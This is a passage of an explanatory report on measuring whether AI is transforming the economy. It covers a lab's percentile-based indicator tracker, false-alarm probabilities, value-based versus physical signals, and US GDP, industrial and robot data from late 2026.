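For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for deviations from the trend that carry over from one period to the next. If the indicator is a share, *s*, the lab first converts it to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which has no upper or lower limit. The lab then uses the fitted model to simulate many possible histories, refits the model to each one, and generates values for the years after 2019. This gives the range of values that chance alone could produce, including the effect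 of errors in estimating the trend.

The lab compares the latest one-year average with that range. A reading at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against transformation, and one between the 20th and 80th percentiles is neutral. A reading from the 80th to just below the 95th percentile is mild evidence for transformation, and one at the 95th or higher is strong evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that annual output growth normally varies around 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 80th percentile is then about 3.3% and the 95th about 4.5%. In the illustration above, output growth would become mild evidence in year 5, when it passes the 80th percentile, and strong evidence in year 6, when it passes the 95th.

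Unusually, the lab centres the simulated range on each indicator's trend value in 2010 and holds the trend flat after that. A share that keeps rising at its old pace therefore eventually counts as evidence of transformation. Suppose a share rises by 0.2 points a year and varies by about one point around its trend. By 2026 it would be 3.2 points above its 2010 level, far past the 95th percentile, even if its pace had not changed since the 1990s. The lab chose this deliberately, because it regards a trend that persists as evidence in itself and wants a falling indicator to recover before it counts in favour of transformation.

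That choice is better suited to testing whether capital is gradually replacing labour than to giving early warning. Both strong readings in July came from indicators that were continuing long trends, so neither marked the start of a new trend.

The tracker is also a weak measure of physical output. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact because it considers leading indicators more speculative, so the tracker will tend to show changes late. Only two of the 12 indicators are physical, and both are national energy totals. The tracker has no series for steel, machine tools or robots, and it does not separate out industrial electricity use.

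### Earlier signals, further from the factory

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) arrange public indicators in the order in which they expect a new technology to affect the economy, starting with what AI can do and how cheaply. Company investment and adoption come next, followed by productivity and jobs. The earliest series include the length of software tasks that AI can complete, the cost of computing chips and South Korean export prices for memory.

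Such signals would probably move years before factory output does. However, they could move even if no surge in physical output ever follows, because better software does not by itself produce robots or power stations.

The investment series have problems too. The largest technology companies' capital spending includes much besides AI. Amazon is consistently the biggest spender, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Companies also lease more and more of their data centres, which lowers their reported spending. A $10 billion purchase of foreign servers has no direct effect on GDP, because it adds $10 billion to investment and subtracts the same amount from net exports. The same would be true of imported robots, so a country could fill its factories with them and see little in GDP until they began producing.

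Soto and colleagues suggest watching the productivity gap between industries highly exposed to AI and other industries. Their high-exposure group contains information, finance and professional services, while manufacturing is in the middle group and construction and utilities are in the low one. If robots transformed building sites and factories, the gap would narrow, and a reader who expected AI to widen it might conclude that its effects were fading.

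### False alarms

Watching many indicators makes it likely that at least one will look unusual by chance. If nothing is happening, each indicator has a 5% chance of reaching the 95th percentile. For 12 independent indicators, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Even when nothing has changed, there is a 1 − 0.8¹² = 93% chance that at least one of 12 independent readings will be mildly high (above the 80th percentile). The chance of at least one strong reading is about even.

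The number of unusual readings matters more than whether there is one. If the 12 indicators were independent and had no trends, an average of 2.4 would reach the 80th percentile by chance, and the probability of six or more doing so would be about 2%. Six did in July 2026. But the indicators are not independent and some have trends, so this is weaker evidence of a change than it looks.

The two strong readings reflect long trends, which the method treats as evidence. Of the other ten indicators, four gave mild readings and none gave strong ones. Four or more out of ten would reach the 80th percentile by chance about 12% of the time, so this result is not very unusual.

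Several indicators also share data or move together, which makes false alarms rarer but more convincing. Output growth feeds into both productivity measures, the software and equipment shares all come from BEA's figures on the capital stock, and electricity generation moves with primary energy use. If the 12 indicators behaved like four independent groups, the chance of at least one strong reading would fall to 19%, and the chance of at least one mild or strong reading to 59%. If all 12 moved in perfect step, the chance of a false strong reading would be only 5%, but all 12 would give it at once, which would look like overwhelming proof.

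Repeated checks, however, make a false strong reading more likely. The lab updates its readings monthly, though each one-year average overlaps heavily with the one before. Over five years, each indicator has five one-year averages that don't overlap, for a total of 60 across all indicators. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false strong reading would be 95%.

A government should interpret an alarm in light of how likely a surge was beforehand. Suppose a surge has a 5% chance of beginning, and a test detects 90% of surges and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. After an alarm, the probability of a surge is about 49%. If the alarm instead goes off when any one of 12 independent indicators passes its threshold, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the combined false alarm rate is 46%. With detection still at 90%, the probability of a surge after an alarm is then only 9%.

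A government could require two different kinds of signal to agree. If robot counts and industrial electricity use each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and were independent, both would give a false alarm together once in 400 cases. In practice, false alarms would coincide more often, because an ordinary industrial boom raises both. Requiring agreement would also delay the warning until the slower signal appeared. In the illustration, both series would have passed their thresholds by the release of February 2031, which would still leave two and a half years.

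### Value-based and physical signals compared

Some signals depend on prices and others on physical quantities. The two types fail in different ways, so a surge that doesn't show up in one could be clear in the other.

| Signal | Speed | What hides a surge | What mimics a surge | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (value) | One month after the quarter, but years before a small sector shows | Falling prices; machines that companies keep | Ordinary booms; price indexes that overstate quality gains | Hard where many sources feed it; easier for a government that controls them |
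| Capital's share of income (value) | Months | Wages that rise during an early hiring boom | Long trends; high profits in a shortage | Companies can shift profits between countries |
| Factory index (value) | Two weeks, with corrections years later | Worker hours that fall while output rises | Recovery from a recession; falling computer prices | Hard to fake, but governments can withhold series |
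| Industrial electricity use (physical) | Two months | Power that factories generate themselves; efficiency gains | Data centres that utilities class as industrial | Hard to fake on the grid; easy to avoid off it |
| Steel and other tonnage (physical) | Three to four weeks | Light products such as robots and chips | Construction booms | Easy where officials must meet targets |
| Robot counts (physical) | Two weeks in China, nine months worldwide | Robots that companies keep; more capable models | Cheap or idle robots | Easy where subsidies reward numbers |

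GDP figures come out months before the worldwide robot count, so the physical signals are not always faster. Their advantage is that they would still show the growth if prices collapsed. However, none of them covers the whole economy, and this is their main weakness, because anyone relying on them has to guess in advance where the surge will begin.

### The readings in late 2026

The latest US figures show strong growth in GDP and weak growth in industry. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualised GDP growth at 4.3%, up from an advance estimate of 3.4%. Gross domestic income grew at nearly the same rate, 4.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI buildout.

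That is above the 3.8% bar, but the bar applies to a full year, and growth over the latest four quarters averaged about 2.2%. Quarterly growth has also varied widely. It was 0.1% in early 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year.

The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production fell by 0.4% in October but was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to webindia123's *US industrial production declines 0.4 pc in October* (2026). Manufacturing rose by 0.3%, but without cars and car parts it slipped by 0.1%. Utility output fell by 4.3% after rising by 4.4% in September, which shows how little one month's figure can mean. KSL's *Manufacturing output rises in September* reports that factory production lost considerable momentum in the third quarter, as conflict in the Middle East disrupted supply chains and raised energy prices. GDP growth was speeding up in the same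 quarter.

One would expect this split from a boom in software and imported computers, because software adds to GDP without factory output and imported servers add nothing to American production. The strongest productivity figures also come from outside industry. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) calculates that real output per worker in that sector rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% for the whole economy. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, and its output per worker had already grown 7.7% a year since 2010.

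Economists disagree about whether AI has shown up in the national figures yet. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said in February that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026). The Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the AI transformation may barely appear in the statistics even when it is well under way, according to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026).

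The evidence on physical output is clearer. American industrial electricity use in August and world steel output in October were both slightly lower than a year earlier. China's count of industrial robots was growing at about half the rate needed to pass the threshold in the illustration. Only the output of humanoid and four-legged robots has been doubling at least once a year, and the world still makes few of either.
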